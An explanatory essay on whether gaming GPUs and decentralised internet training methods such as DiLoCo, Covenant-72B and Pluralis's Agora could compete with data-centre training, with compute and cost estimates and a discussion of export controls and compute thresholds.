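Extra CPU sales give Intel and AMD more money for new designs. But the customers buying these extra CPUs want them to run ordinary code with many branches, and have little reason to pay for large matrix units as well. CPUs could still take over some inference with small models, where an accelerator would be idle most of the time.

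### Training with rare synchronisation

The chips in an ordinary training run exchange updates several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years over home connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

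Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round the problem in 2023. Their method, DiLoCo, lets each group of chips train alone for up to 500 steps before it synchronises with the others, with only a small loss of quality. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a more elaborate version, which about 20 participants at a time used to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet:

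1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each one trains alone for 30 steps, which takes 20 minutes.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones to find the total change.
4. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and keeps the 64 largest in each. A change takes up 14 bits, 12 for its position and 2 for its rounded value. The participant saves what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes.
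5. It uploads the result. A checking program tests whether the contributions improve the model and rejects poor or copied work.
6. Everyone downloads the accepted changes, averages them and updates the model, so that all the copies are identical again.

Compression shrank each block 146-fold, from 131,072 bits to 896. Synchronising took 70 seconds per round, so the GPUs were computing about 94% of the time.

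An ordinary home connection would have been too slow for this. With 72 billion parameters, each upload is about 2 gigabytes, and a participant has to download 19 of them. Downloading them in 70 seconds requires a connection of more than 4 gigabits per second. Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 megabits per second for each node, which may mean each GPU. If a whole household shared 500 megabits per second, the downloads would take ten minutes, half as long as the training between rounds of downloads.

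The finished model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. The run is good evidence that scattered data-centre chips can train a model together, but each participant needed at least eight B200s, so it provides no evidence that gaming cards can do the same.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues at Pluralis Research, 2026) provides a better test of consumer hardware. The company trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days and let outsiders join with their own GPUs. Of the outside machines, 55% had consumer cards (RTX 4090s and 5090s) and the rest had professional ones. Agora splits the model into seven stages, and each GPU holds only one, so no participant needs enough memory for the whole model. The model is designed so that the GPUs can compress the data they send between stages by a factor of 100.

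Pluralis supplied about 44 of the roughly 100 GPUs running at any time in the distributed training run, including all those for the first and last stages, and volunteers supplied the rest. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the training error stayed close to that of a comparable data-centre run. The network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed.

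### How many gaming cards a frontier run needs

Pluralis's run took 3.08 × 10²² operations over 40 days on 100 GPUs, or about 90 teraflops per GPU. At that rate, one GPU would complete 7.8 × 10²⁰ operations in 100 days. The next table divides the number of operations in several training runs by that figure.

| Training run | Operations | Cards needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 3.08 × 10²² | 40 |
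| Covenant-72B, the largest internet run by March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 610 |
| Marin, an open model trained in a data centre, 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3,200 |
| A frontier model of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 640,000 |
| A run that fills a one-gigawatt data centre | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 million |

The sizes of the Covenant and Marin runs are calculated at six operations per active parameter per token. Marin's run is about five times the size of Covenant's, even though Marin is a public research project rather than a leading AI company. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes Marin's GPUs as a gift from a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The frontier figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate that models such as xAI's Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest training runs over the internet in 2025.

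At $5,000 each, 640,000 gaming cards would cost $3.2 billion, not counting the PCs that hold them. About 77,000 B300s running at 30% of their peak speed could do the same work for $3.3 billion. The gaming cards would draw 368 megawatts, and the B300s would draw 108. Buying gaming cards for such a run would make little sense at those prices, so the case for them depends on using cards that people already own.

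Memory makes the task harder than it appears from the table. Training a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 terabytes at the earlier figure of 16 bytes per parameter, so one copy would occupy 500 RTX 5090s. The network would hold 1,280 copies, and training copies separately wastes computation. Epoch AI reports that with DiLoCo, going from one copy to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 1,280 copies would need about four times as much computation, or 2.6 million cards. Newer methods may lose less, but no one has tested them with that many copies.

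Recruiting the owners may be the hardest part. Pluralis had more volunteers than it could use, but only 612 tried to join. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, was the largest project of this kind. At its peak speed, it would have completed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, 4% of the number in the table's frontier run.

Paying people to contribute hardware could attract more of it than relying on goodwill. According to Epoch AI, the computers that maintain Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, roughly the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. But Bitcoin's history suggests that gaming GPUs might not stay competitive. Its first miners used PCs and then gaming GPUs, until specialised chips in large buildings made both unprofitable. A network that paid for AI training would probably attract data-centre chips too, as Covenant's did.

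The computation used in the largest AI training runs conducted over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the networks used for internet training could become 30 to 3,000 times as large, but does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

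Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware better. A home computer can download a slightly outdated copy of the model, generate answers and send back only the text, while a central cluster updates the weights. In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating answers used four times as much computation as those doing the training. Mass-market chips could therefore take over part of a training run, as long as the model fits on them.

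### When a smaller model is good enough

Workstations displaced the minisupercomputer without matching Convex's largest machines, because most customers could accept a slower machine they did not have to share. Mass-market chips might succeed in the same way if small models became good enough for most buyers.

Open models are getting closer to that point. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. A commenter in the discussion *How far behind are open models* argues that usefulness has fixed thresholds, which an open model can pass even while the best models stay ahead. The commenter has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes uses Qwen3.6 27B, partly because it requires close supervision, which helps the programmer understand the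 code.

But open models can be large. Kimi K3 would take up 1.6 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, or the memory of about 50 RTX 5090s. A company that switches to it from Claude may save money, but still has to rent data-centre chips. The work would move to mass-market hardware only if companies switched to models as small as Qwen3.6 27B.

Training such a model takes far less computation than a frontier run. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 12 times as many as the Covenant run. This would occupy 7,500 gaming cards for 100 days. Training small models is probably the most plausible way for consumer hardware to produce models that people would pay to use. However, small models perform as well as they do partly because developers train them on larger models' answers.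 Workstations did not depend on minisupercomputers in this way. If buyers stopped paying for the largest models, the small ones might improve more slowly too.

So far, buyers have kept spending heavily on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, after growth of fourfold a year. Epoch AI also gave six leading models tasks from its own work in November, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. As long as even the best models fall short on work that customers value, a better model is worth more to them than a cheaper one. Open models have not been catching up either. Epoch AI found that the best open models of any size had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate.

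If the best models improve quickly, a model that stays six to twelve months behind them will also be able to do more each year, so even a constant lag can change what customers buy. Customers with simple tasks, such as sorting documents, would leave first, as those whose programs vectorised poorly did around 1990. The customers who still needed the largest machines in the 1990s were too few to support Convex, but such customers now provide most of the money for AI hardware.

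### Export controls and compute thresholds

Governments regulate AI partly through its hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large data centres are attractive targets for regulation because they are easy to detect and belong to a few organisations. Replacing GPUs with TPUs in the same data centres would make little difference to regulators, but training on mass-market chips would be much harder to regulate.

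American export controls already cover some gaming cards. The October 2023 rules set a limit on a chip's speed in teraflops multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The RTX 4090 exceeded this limit, so Nvidia made a slower version for China. Few consumer products are that fast. If ordinary gaming cards were enough for training, the government would have to lower the limit to cover millions of them, and it could do nothing about those already in people's homes.

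A newer US rule depends even more on data centres. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A network of home PCs has no data-centre operator to apply for a licence. But the networks of 2026 could replace only a tiny part of the computing power a Chinese developer rents abroad.

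Compute thresholds apply to a model once its training passes a certain number of operations, whatever chips its developer uses. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10²⁶. At Pluralis's rate, reaching those thresholds in 100 days would take 13,000 and 130,000 cards respectively. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the European threshold, but a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would pass that threshold in 50 days.

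Enforcing a threshold also requires someone to hold responsible. Pluralis would have been easy to find, since it decided who could join and ran essential parts of the network. A network without such an organiser would be much harder to regulate. Epoch AI concludes that regulation based on large data centres cannot reach models small enough to be trained over the internet. The maximum size of those models will rise as the networks grow.

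Local inference weakens other kinds of control much sooner. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can watch for misuse and cut off the customers responsible, but nobody can do this once the model is on a home PC. A threshold would still apply when the developer trained the model, so regulators would have to act before its release.

The methods for training over the internet may help large companies more than volunteers. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a ten-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI, which published it, expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Each site would still use about as much power as a large city's homes and would be hard to hide, but a government would have to add up the computation at all twelve to measure the run.
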